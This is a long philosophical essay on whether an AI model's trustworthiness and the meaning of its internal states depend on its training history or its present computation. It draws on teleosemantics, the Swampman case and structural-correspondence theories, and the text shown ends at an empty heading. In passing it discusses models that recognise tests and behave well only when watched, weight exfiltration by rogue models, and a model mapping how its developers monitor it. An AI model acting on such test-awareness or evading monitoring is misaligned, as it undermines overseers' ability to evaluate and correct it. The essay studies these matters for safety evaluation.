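# Does an AI system's trustworthiness depend on its training history or only on its current computation?

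## What is being asked, and what counts as evidence that a model is aligned?

An AI model is aligned when it acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Before releasing a model, a developer gathers evidence of alignment by giving the model trial conversations and tasks, examining its internal computation, and reviewing its training. This evidence concerns one particular model, but people then apply it to other models, sometimes without noticing.

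Suppose a laboratory tests a language model for three months and concludes that hospitals can safely use it on patient records. A hospital then copies the model's files onto its own computers. A company trains a smaller model to imitate a million of the original model's answers. The laboratory loses its own files and trains the model again from scratch with the same data and settings. Which of these three models can we trust on the basis of the original tests, and which need tests of their own?

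The answer depends on what makes a model trustworthy. If only a model's current computation matters, there is excellent reason to apply the test results to the hospital's copy, which performs the same computation, but the retrained model needs its own tests. If a model's history also matters, the retrained model's past gives some reason to trust it, even though almost none of the numbers inside it match the original's.

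### Copies, second runs and students

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions that uses learned numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. The weights and the software that runs them determine how the model responds to an input.

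Training sets a model's weights, starting from random values. The training program repeatedly feeds in a batch of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. This stage is called pretraining. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with particular manners and scruples. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure, and a checkpoint is a set of weights saved along the way. A test result directly describes one checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests of those models, calls checkpoints "snapshots" and gives results for the final ones unless it notes otherwise.

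Developers constantly make exact copies of a model by copying its file, since a popular model has to run on many machines at once. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two products with identical weights and different safeguards. For the previous pair, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar", because the two are "the same underlying model". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main dangers that a rogue employee or a rogue model copies the weights out of the company, after which an adversary could train the safety measures away. The retrained model would no longer be an exact copy.

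The laboratory's retrained model comes from a second run with the same data, architecture (the layout of the network) and settings, but the two runs differ by chance. A number called the seed fixes a run's controlled randomness, so a run with a new seed starts from different weights and meets the data in a different order. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated the training of five sizes of Pythia, an existing family of small language models, with nine new seeds each, producing 45 new runs and about 7,000 new checkpoints. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, which made it possible to vary either while holding the other fixed. Large commercial runs involve more chance, for example in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks for rewards and learns from its own randomly drawn attempts.

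Safety testing often ignores the difference between a training recipe and a single run of it. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues observe in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) that jailbreak benchmarks test one checkpoint and treat the result as a property of the pretraining data and the safety training. This draws a conclusion about the recipe from only one of the many models it could have produced.

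The small company used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In soft-label distillation, the student trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. In hard-label distillation, it trains on a token drawn from those probabilities, which in practice means training on text the teacher wrote. For example, if a user asks for a colleague's password, the teacher might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 as the first word of its reply, "Sure" 0.2 and "Why" 0.1. A soft-label student would receive all three probabilities, while a hard-label student would receive only one word, which would be "Sorry" seven times in ten.

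With unlimited data, hard-label and soft-label training pull the student toward the same target. In hard-label training, the student's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came up. If the student currently gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this penalty averages about 0.89 over many draws. Of that, 0.80 is the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely the teacher spreads its own probabilities, and no student can get below it. The remaining 0.09 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. Soft-label training typically reduces this divergence directly. Wang and colleagues note that the two methods can still produce different students when data is finite and the student is small. The company in the example probably had to use hard labels, since soft labels require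 the teacher's probabilities, and according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) many closed models' interfaces do not expose them.

Under either method, the student never receives the teacher's weights, and it gets the teacher's guidance only on the texts in its training set. A million answers about filing patient records may include very few examples of what to do when someone asks for the records to be destroyed. When the student is in use, it continues its own text, and one odd word can lead it into a passage unlike anything the teacher produced. Some developers have the student write and the teacher score the result, but that again requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

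| | Weights | Recipe | What connects it to the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same | Same, and the same run | Someone copied the file |
| Distilled student | Different | Different | It learned from the tested model's outputs |
| Retrained model | Different | Same, but a new run | Both runs followed one recipe |

### What each kind of evidence is about

A finding about one model carries over to a second when it supports the same conclusion about both. Whether it does depends partly on what the finding was about. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 used several kinds of evidence, including behavioural evaluations, white-box probing of the model's internals and a review of its training data.

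Behavioural tests examine a model's function in the mathematical sense, the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report, as evidence about a model's motives, logs of misbehaviour in actual use and the results of "honeypot" evaluations, which are staged situations where misbehaviour would seem advantageous. However many such tests a developer runs, they cover only a tiny and possibly skewed sample of the function. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment. Good behaviour in tests is then evidence about inputs that resemble tests, and the inputs that matter most may not resemble them.

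Findings about internals concern a model's mechanism, the way it gets from input to output. One pocket calculator might multiply, while another might look answers up in a stored table. No test limited to the problems in the table can distinguish them, but anyone who opened the cases could predict that the second will fail on a larger number. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) similarly contrasts methods that shape a model's outputs with interpretability, which examines the hidden computations behind them. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that uses the model's intermediate numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is treating a situation as a test. Such work can in principle reveal a disposition that has not yet appeared in the model's behaviour, but only if the researcher interprets the numbers correctly.

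Training records show what the training process encouraged. When Anthropic reviewed the practice tasks it had used for Mythos 5.1, it found that some had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. That finding gives a reason to suspect a bad habit in the finished model and helps evaluators decide where to look for it. They need evidence of the model's behaviour to tell whether the habit took hold and whether it spread to tasks outside the training set. Anthropic then removed the faulty tasks from later runs, an example of how developers seldom repeat a training recipe exactly.

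The literature is less settled on how to treat training records as evidence than on how to treat tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use, into seven categories. Testing belongs to the "empirical" category and findings about the model's workings to the "mechanistic" one, but no category is named for training history. Yet for the retrained model in the example, training history is most of the available evidence until new test results come in.

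Whether evidence about one model applies to another depends on the kind of evidence. A behavioural finding should apply to any model that computes the same function, a finding about internals to any model with the same mechanism, and a training record to any model produced by the same process. The hospital's copy meets all three conditions, provided the hospital runs it in the same way. The company's student has at most a similar function, over the range of texts on which it learned to imitate its teacher. The retrained model shares only the part of the process that the recipe controls, and only experiments can show how much of a model's function and mechanism that part determines.

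### Trust, reliance and two questions about history

"Trustworthy" may demand more than any of this evidence could show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers hold that trusting someone means relying on them plus something more. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray them, whereas a friend who fails to turn up might. Philosophers disagree about what the extra element is; candidates include goodwill and moral commitment in the trusted person. Some require only that relying on the person carries a low risk, and their critics object that this erases the distinction between trust and reliance. An AI model is not obviously like the clock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports the philosopher Karen Jones's view that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents,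 "natural or artificial".

Evidence of alignment bears primarily on reliance, that is, on whether the model will do what people count on it to do. Anyone who means more than this by "trustworthy" has to say what else it requires, and some accounts of trustworthiness include facts about the past in that additional requirement.

A model's history can matter to its trustworthiness in two ways, which arguments about AI models easily confuse. The constitutive question is whether history is part of what trustworthiness is, so that a model with the wrong past would be untrustworthy however it now worked. The evidential question is whether a model's history helps us find out if it is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives mosquito bites as an example of something defined partly by its history. A surgeon could make an indistinguishable mark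 on the skin, but it would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito bit anyone. With cancer, history is only evidence. Radiation can cause cancer, so a doctor will want to know about a patient's exposure, but whether the patient has cancer depends on the body's present state.

Organic food shows both roles in a single product. *Genetically modified organisms* (McEvoy 2011), a policy memorandum of the US Department of Agriculture, considers a farmer who follows every rule and never plants modified seed, but whose crop tests positive for modified material. The crop may keep its organic status because certification is "process based". If the farmer had planted modified seed, the crop would lose that status. How the maize was grown therefore determines whether it is organic, but for a shopper who wants maize with no modified material in it, that history is only useful but fallible evidence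 of what the maize contains now.

Trustworthiness might be like "organic", which depends on how food was produced, or like "free of modified material", which depends only on what the food contains. A developer who favours the second comparison still has reason to read the training records carefully, because her tests cover few of the situations the model will meet and she may learn something about the rest from the records. If she knew everything about the model's present computation, the records would add nothing about its future behaviour, just as a patient's radiation history adds nothing about whether he has a tumour once a biopsy is conclusive. Philosophers and statisticians say in such cases that one fact screens off another. Nobody knows a large model that completely, so its training history can be valuable evidence even if it is no part of trustworthiness itself. For someone who favours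 the comparison with organic food, complete knowledge of the present computation would still leave open whether the model is trustworthy, and no further testing could settle it.

The constitutive question also arises about the evidence itself. When a researcher reports that a pattern of activity in a model represents "this is a test", something must give the pattern that meaning rather than another or none. History-based theories of content hold that the model's training does this. If they are right, two models could have identical weights and still differ in what their internal states mean.

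## Do a model's internal states get their meaning from its training?

Suppose a hospital's model writes to a nurse that a patient has no allergies, when the patient's file lists a penicillin allergy. The model may have misread the file, or it may have read the file correctly and written something else. We would call it dishonest only in the second case, but the nurse sees the same words in both. The cases differ in whether some state inside the model correctly represented the allergy while the model wrote the opposite. Intentions also require states that represent things. For example, a model cannot intend to copy its own weights unless something in it represents those weights.

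*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the hypothesis that language models represent whether sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful in many contexts. It proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. To be a belief, a state must first be about something, which philosophers call its content. Papineau explains content through truth conditions in *Teleosemantics*. On his account, a representation portrays the world as being a certain way, so it is true if the world is that way and false if not.

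Correlation alone does not give a state truth conditions. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but, as Cojocariu (2026) observes in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, nobody thinks they have content. A probe might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model is being tested, and also in the 3% of real hospital conversations where a doctor happens to describe a case in the style of an exam question. The pattern could mean "this is a test", in which case the model is mistaken in those conversations, or "this reads like an exam question", in which case it is right every time. The correlations fit both readings equally well, so an evaluator who reports that the model "thinks it is being tested" is assuming the first.

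### Function and error

Teleosemantics, the main history-based theory of content, explains a state's content in such cases by what the state is for. The theory starts from biological functions, and its best-known defenders are Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske, David Papineau and Karen Neander.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the dominant view in the philosophy of biology, this is because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why animals still have hearts. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan called this a proper function and applied the idea to language as well as organs, arguing that people keep reproducing a word or grammatical form because it has served some stable function.

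A thing can have a proper function it cannot perform. A heart deformed from birth has never pumped, but pumping is still its function because it comes from a line of hearts that did pump. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan argues that definitions of function that ignore history cannot adequately account for such cases. If a heart's function were whatever it can do now, the deformed heart's inability to pump would not count as a malfunction.

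Teleosemantics extends this to states that carry information. Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly crosses its view, and the frog strikes with its tongue. Frogs today have these cells because ancestors whose cells fired at flies ate better than those whose cells fired at shadows. The firing therefore has the function of indicating a fly, and that function gives it its content. If the cells fire when an experimenter flicks a pellet past, they indicate a fly where there is none, so the frog has made an error.

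A state can have a meaning even if it is wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that an animal benefits from an oversensitive predator alarm, because a false alarm does it little harm while a missed predator may kill it. Such an alarm might correlate better with rustling grass than with predators. Natural selection kept the alarm because of the few times a predator was there, so the alarm means "predator".

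Selection can also happen within one lifetime, through learning. In Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a state that already indicates some condition comes to control a movement because it indicates that condition, as when rewards teach a rat to press a lever on hearing a tone. Language models have no biological ancestors, so the theory can apply to them only if training counts as selection of this kind.

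Even a clear history may not settle what a state represents. Cojocariu describes the frog's state as detecting flies. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), describe the equivalent state in toads as representing small, dark, moving objects. A pellet is such an object, so on their description the animal has made no error. In the ponds where these animals evolved, small, dark, moving things were mostly insects, so selection for responding to one was also selection for responding to the other. Similarly, if everything that read like an exam question during the hospital model's training was a test, we cannot tell from the training history whether the model's pattern represents being a test or reading like an exam question.

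### A duplicate with no past

If functions come from history, something with no history has no functions. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact molecular duplicate of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends and goes home to Davidson's house, but it did not evolve and has never learned anything. According to teleosemantics, nothing in its head has a function, so nothing in its head is about the friends, the house or anything else.

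Davidson accepted that the duplicate would have no thoughts. Many other philosophers find this so absurd that they reject any theory that implies it. In *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, Papineau (2022) states their objection that representation surely depends on how a system is built now, not on where it came from.

Papineau answers that teleosemantics is a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H2O, and does not try to capture our intuitions. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. It would not be water, and chemists would have no reason to revise their theory if someone felt that it was. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he therefore calls Swampman "not even the start of an objection". Millikan similarly offers her account of function as a theoretical definition,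 not an analysis of the ordinary concept.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, replies that calling Swampman a fiction does not answer the objection, because it can be rebuilt without a fictitious creature. The comparison with water is also weaker than it looks. Water's composition explains how it behaves, including when it freezes and boils. Swampman's present brain explains his behaviour as fully as Davidson's brain explained Davidson's. Davidson's history explains how his brain came to be that way, but it is not obvious that a theory of content should explain this.

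Other defenders try to weaken the intuition. Dretske imagines a whirlwind assembling a car identical, molecule for molecule, to his Toyota Tercel. The needle on its fuel gauge may happen to match the level in the tank, but nobody made the needle to show anything, so Dretske concludes that it does not represent the fuel. He hopes that anyone who agrees about the gauge will also agree about Swampman.

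*Teleosemantics and Swampman* starts from a claim that most philosophers already grant, that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother because he has never met her. The paper then compares the brain to a machine that makes scale models. The machine takes a mould of a hat and produces a small plastic hat, which is a model of that hat because the mould came from it. If a faulty machine produced a blob that looked like Elvis Presley, the blob would not be a model of him. If the brain forms all its concepts by taking impressions of the world, Swampman lacks the concepts of water and red for the same reason he lacks the concept of Davidson's mother.

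The paper does allow Swampman a substitute for content. The structure of his brain matches his surroundings as well as Davidson's did, so he can find his way around the house, just as a hiker could work out the layout of the house from a stone that happened to have the same shape. Observers can assign contents to Swampman's states for convenience, but they cannot find him in error. If one of his states fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing determines which of the two he is wrong about, whereas with Davidson they could find out which tree the concept came from. Allowing this substitute is a large concession, because the assigned contents would predict Swampman's behaviour as well as the real ones predict Davidson's, so history adds only a standard by which a state can be wrong.

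### How training might give states a function

The internal states of a language model are vectors, long lists of numbers that it computes from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such vectors could be about dogs or uranium, and not just other words, without depending on a human to interpret them. Drawing on teleosemantics, they say that a state must carry information about what it represents, and that a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

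They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. People who have seen and handled things wrote the training text, and the patterns in it reflect the world they were describing. Similarly, most of us have only read or heard about enriched uranium, but our thoughts about it still refer to uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of artificial selection, but it differs from evolution in one important way, because mutations are random and the changes that training makes to the weights are not. This difference doesn't seem to matter to the theory, which requires only that a state is present because of what it did. If some internal activity helped the model give the right output, training strengthened the weights that produced it. But in pretraining the right output is always the next token, and predicting tokens seems to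 be a task about language alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is preference fine-tuning, a part of post-training. In the best-known version, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt according to norms such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. An answer's truth depends on the world and not just on its wording. Training therefore preserves internal states that track the facts, because they help the model say true things, and these states acquire the function of tracking those facts. A model that often makes things up can still have this function but fail at it, as the frog does with the pellet.

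They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone could be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network that works out the situation and predicts from it can need fewer weights than one that memorises strings of words. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues (2023) trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal next moves depend on the position and whose turn it is.

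Li and colleagues found that the network's internal activity encoded the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then identified the directions in that activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. The network was therefore using the encoding to predict moves, and training plausibly preserved the encoding for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most text has nothing like the fixed pieces and strict rules of a game.

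Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either pretraining or fine-tuning gives a model's internal states content. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A network trained on enough of it would predict the next word very well, even though its states would not be about anything, so good prediction does not show that a model represents the world. As for fine-tuning, he points out that models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before it, and he finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states have content.

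His argument about fine-tuning is the weaker of the two. A proper function depends on why a state persists, not on how much training produced it, so a short second stage of training can give a new function to a state built during a long first stage. The artificial language is a problem for any general claim about pretraining, but it doesn't rule out cases like Othello, where researchers can compare the network's states with an actual board position.

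### Truth, or what people believe?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies teleosemantics to language models and concludes instead that a pretrained model's features represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together). In its account, fine-tuning then redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs.

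Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of medical answers, each with one true answer and one false. In 950 pairs they prefer the true answer. In the other 50 they prefer the false one because they share an outdated belief about a drug. An internal state that tracks the truth would lead the model to the preferred answer 950 times, while a state that tracks the raters' beliefs would do so all 1,000 times. If both states are available to the model, training will favour the one that tracks the raters' beliefs.

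This is a worse version of the frog's problem. The small dark objects in the frog's pond were nearly always flies, but the training data includes cases where what people believe is false, and in those cases training rewards the model for matching the belief. A model that repeats the outdated advice would then be performing its function correctly, whereas on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account it would be misrepresenting the drug. This matters for honesty because, if a model's states represented only what people believe, none of them would represent the truth as distinct from common opinion, and the model could neither report that truth nor hide it.

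The argument is weaker when a program decides the reward by checking a mathematical answer or running the model's code, because no rater's opinion then affects the reward. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to models that control robots, where training preserves some states because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world. The argument still applies to questions that no program can check, including many that matter for safety, such as why a model did what it did.

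Cojocariu's objection would apply even if the raters were always right. The frog whose internal states acquire content will itself starve if those states fail. A language model receives only a score for a piece of text, while the raters are in contact with the world. He argues that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters. He compares the model to a map drawn from other maps, and imagines settlers taking an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers' language would soon adapt to a place where going outside is lethal, but the model would keep suggesting a step outside for fresh air until somebody trained it on the settlers' writing.

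This objection combines two complaints. One is that someone else does the selecting. That does not seem to rule out content, since a handler decides when to reward a sniffer dog, and the dog's signal still means explosives. The other is that the model never encounters the things it writes about, whereas the dog smells the explosives itself. This difference matters more, but it concerns how the model gets its information, not whether training selected it for having that information.

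The uranium example answers part of this second complaint, but Cojocariu can reply that a person who reads about uranium has handled many other things, while a model trained only on text has handled nothing. The Mars example is weaker than it appears, because evolved states go out of date too. A frog in a new pond full of drifting black seeds might keep snapping at them for the rest of its life.

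### Content from use, and meaning in the words

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues against using training history to identify functions in AI systems. AI systems are artefacts, and on this view a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A part's function is whatever it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows about the part. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. Forming those plates was the minerals' function, even though the builders didn't know this. The paper calls these "deployment functions" and argues that they suit researchers who study a model's internals, because those researchers mostly want to know how a part helps with the tasks people now use the model for.

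The proposal creates a problem for safety work. A model might learn to recognise tests and behave well only when it detects one. Recognising tests doesn't help it answer nurses' questions, so on this account the state that detects them would have no deployment function and therefore no content. But an evaluator would want to say that the state represents "this is a test". Teleosemantics allows this description if training preserved the state because recognising tests increased the model's reward.

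Grindrod asks whether the sentences a model writes have meaning, not whether its internal states do. He uses Millikan's account of public language, which holds that speakers keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because hearers respond to it in ways that benefit both sides. On this account, the function of declarative sentences is to give hearers true beliefs. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned" has not used that sentence, because the history of those words did not affect the shape of the trail. But a language model reproduces words because of how people have used them, which it learned from an enormous record of that use, so its words belong to the same lineage as ours.

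If Grindrod is right, "no known allergies" means the same on the nurse's screen as it would if a doctor had written it, and in this case it is false. We could then call the model's output inaccurate without knowing anything about its internal states, but that would not be enough to call it a lie. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* instead argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have.

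### What the theory implies for copies, students and second runs

According to teleosemantics, when a hospital copies a model's file, the copy's states have the same functions as the original's, because the copy descends from a model that training shaped, much as a new heart descends from earlier hearts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that a system that incorporates a trained language model may inherit the content of that model's states, and that the states keep their content if engineers connect the model to a robot without further training. On this view, if researchers have correctly identified what a pattern represents in the original, it represents the same thing in the hospital's copy.

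A chance duplicate is different. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained one. It would answer every prompt as the trained model does, but they conclude that its states would have no functions and no content, at least at first. No laboratory will ever encounter such a model. If every setting were equally likely, the chance of matching a model with a billion 16-bit weights would be one in 2 to the power of 16 billion.

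The case still shows that, under this theory, two models could have identical files and yet only one be capable of lying. No examination of the files or the models' behaviour could reveal which one it was. The result would be different if functions came from deployment, because the duplicate's states would acquire functions as soon as a hospital put it to work.

A distilled student model receives none of its teacher's weights, so it does not inherit the teacher's internal states. Distillation selects the student's states for matching the teacher's outputs. Cojocariu describes language models as selected to match the outputs of a process that is in contact with the world, though the models themselves are not. The same description fits the student, with the teacher as an extra step between it and the world.

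Suppose the teacher wrongly treats two drugs as safe to combine, and the student learns to repeat this. The student has made an error if its states have the function of tracking facts about drugs, but it has succeeded if their function is to track what the teacher would say. When the teacher is accurate, tracking the facts may be the most efficient way to match it, just as tracking the board helps to predict moves in Othello. When the teacher is wrong, distillation still rewards the student for matching it. Evidence that some state in the teacher represents the truth therefore does not show that the student has a state with the same content. If the student began as a pretrained model, its states also have functions from that earlier training. On Grindrod's account, the student's words keep their meaning, because it learned them from a teacher that had learned them from people.

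The retrained model does not descend from the original either, but the same kind of selection shaped both. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, and in both animals eyes are for seeing. By the same reasoning, two runs of one recipe should produce states with similar functions, even if those states are in different places in the two networks. But a state's function depends on which states training preserved and why, and the recipe may not determine that. If a model could earn most of its rewards either by tracking the truth or by tracking what raters believe, one run might produce a model that tracks the truth and another a model that tracks raters' beliefs. The two models' states would then differ in content despite the common recipe.

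According to teleosemantics, then, the retrained model is closer to the original than the chance duplicate is, because the retrained model's states at least have functions. But a hospital choosing between the two based on the original's test results should choose the duplicate, because it is certain to behave as the original did.

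## Could present structure alone fix what a model's states mean?

Anyone who thinks two identical files cannot differ in meaning needs a theory on which a state's content depends on how things are now. Philosophers have developed two main theories of this kind. In the first, relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things in the world, and each state represents the thing in the matching position. In the second, a state's content is its role in inference and action. If either theory is right, a researcher could in principle work out what a model's states mean from its weights, software and present surroundings, without consulting the training records.

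### Maps inside a network

A road map can guide a driver because the spacing of the dots on the paper matches the spacing of the towns. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence, and many think brains represent things this way. Artiga (2026) lists ten works that defend some version of the view and quotes Piccinini, who sees "an emerging consensus" in its favour.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an exact definition. Let v1, v2 and so on be internal states, and let V be a relation that can hold between two of them. Let H be a relation that can hold between two things in the world. V and H correspond if there is a function f that assigns each state to a thing in such a way that, for every pair of states,

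V(vi, vj) holds if and only if H(f(vi), f(vj)) holds.

Suppose a model that helps a hospital arrange transfers has three internal states, a, b and c. Each is a vector, so we can measure the distances between them, which are 1.63 units from a to b, 1.13 from b to c and 2.62 from a to c. In a straight line, it is about 163 km from London to Birmingham, 113 km from Birmingham to Manchester and 262 km from London to Manchester. Let f map a to London, b to Birmingham and c to Manchester. Let V be "less than 2 units apart" and H be "less than 200 km apart". V holds between a and b and between b and c, but not between a and c. H holds for the first two pairs of cities but not for the third, so V and H correspond under f.

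The states and cities would still correspond if we swapped London and Manchester, because Birmingham is within 200 km of both. The exact distances rule out the swap, because it would pair the 1.63 units between a and b with the 113 km between Manchester and Birmingham. The more relations a correspondence has to preserve, the fewer assignments fit. In Shea's example, each unlabelled dot on a map picks out a particular town by its position relative to everything else on the map. In the same way, state a might represent London because of its position relative to the other states.

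In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) reviews several cases where researchers have found patterns like this in real language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar internal activity. The match with a standard map of colour was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in a model's activity that put historical events in roughly chronological order.

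If a state represents whatever it matches, it is hard to see how it could ever be wrong, since an inaccurate map of London would be an accurate map of somewhere else. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, answers by separating a representation's content from its target, which is what the system needs to represent at that moment. He imagines a chess program that is considering a series of moves and needs to represent the board as it would stand afterwards. It represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the moves. Cummins locates the error in the mismatch between the content, which is the stalemate, and the target, which is the position after the moves.

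A hospital's model could go wrong in the same way if its internal picture matched a patient with no allergies when its target was a patient allergic to penicillin. For Cummins, a representation's content is intrinsic, so what the picture represents does not depend on how the model uses it. The target does depend on use, because it is whatever that part of the system has the function of representing.

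### What a state does

According to functional-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, a state's meaning depends on how the system uses it. A state might mean "this patient is allergic to penicillin" because the model enters it on reading a record that lists the allergy, moves from it to "do not give amoxicillin", and then writes a warning to the nurse. A chance duplicate of the model would make the same transitions, so its states would have the same roles and, on these theories, the same meanings.

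A theory that fixes a state's meaning by its transitions to other states also has trouble with errors. Suppose a model moves from a state that seems to mean "the patient is allergic to penicillin" to "amoxicillin is safe". Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so the model may have made a mistake. But the first state may instead mean that the patient is allergic to some other drug, in which case there is no mistake. If every transition helps to fix the meaning, the second interpretation is always correct and the model can never reason badly. If only some transitions count, the theory has to specify which, and we can't pick out the correct ones without already knowing what the state means.

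It is also hard to explain by functional role alone which particular things in the world a state is about. Someone who thinks of water as a colourless liquid that is good to drink could reason in the same way in a place where a different chemical fitted that description. Two-factor theories therefore add to conceptual role what Cummins describes as "some causal or historical connection to the environment". If that connection is historical, two models can have the same functional roles and still differ in content. A trained model's word "water" traces back to people who drank H2O, while a chance duplicate of the model has no such connection.

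### Why correspondences are cheap

The main objection to structural correspondence is that it is too easy to find. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation. We can assign a pen, a cup and a coin to London, Birmingham and Manchester respectively, and define V as the relation that holds between two of these objects exactly when their cities are less than 200 km apart. V holds between the pen and the cup and between the cup and the coin, so the objects correspond to England just as the model's states do.

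This is a version of Newman's problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. Newman pointed out that if any relation counts, knowing that the world has a certain structure means knowing little more than how many things are in it.

The same trick works on an untrained network with random weights. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair 20 of its states with 20 cities, and for each we can define a relation among the states that mirrors the distances between the cities. If any correspondence were enough to give states content, this network would represent the map of England and every seating plan for 20 guests.

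The usual reply is that a correspondence gives states content only if the system exploits it. Shea sets two conditions for a correspondence to be exploitable. The system's processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the world must be significant for the tasks the system performs. To fix content, the correspondence must also help explain how the system performs those tasks. The relation we invented for the pen, the cup and the coin fails the first condition, because nothing on the desk responds to it.

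Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a great achievement because it produced a sheet of paper on which people could easily compare distances corresponding to those that mattered to the colonial government.

Shea's main biological example is a rat's sense of place. Certain cells in the hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. When the rat is at rest, these cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes it could take. The evidence suggests that the rat uses the sequences to plan, and Shea supposes for simplicity that it follows the shortest one that leads to food. The rat then uses the links between cells as a driver uses distances on a paper map. Slight differences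 in the cells' colour might also happen to mirror something in the room, but nothing in the rat's brain responds to them.

Some correspondences that look useful fail this test. Honeybees dance to show other bees where to find nectar, and different dances correspond neatly to different directions. But according to Shea, a bee watching a dance relies on the correlation between that dance and a direction. It does not compare the dance with others, so the relations among dances play no part in its behaviour.

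*Representation and unexploited content* argues that a representation can have content that its system cannot yet exploit, and that theories of cognition need to allow for this. This is a difficulty for anyone who ties content to use. A walker who learns to read contour lines seems to discover what her map showed all along, but if content required exploitation, the lines would have begun to represent hills only when she learned to read them. Shea recognises a looser category of potentially exploitable correspondences, which a system could come to use after a small adjustment, but in his account these do not yet fix content. The difference could matter for safety, because a model might contain an accurate map of how its developers monitor it before any of its processing uses that map.

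### Does exploiting a correspondence require a past?

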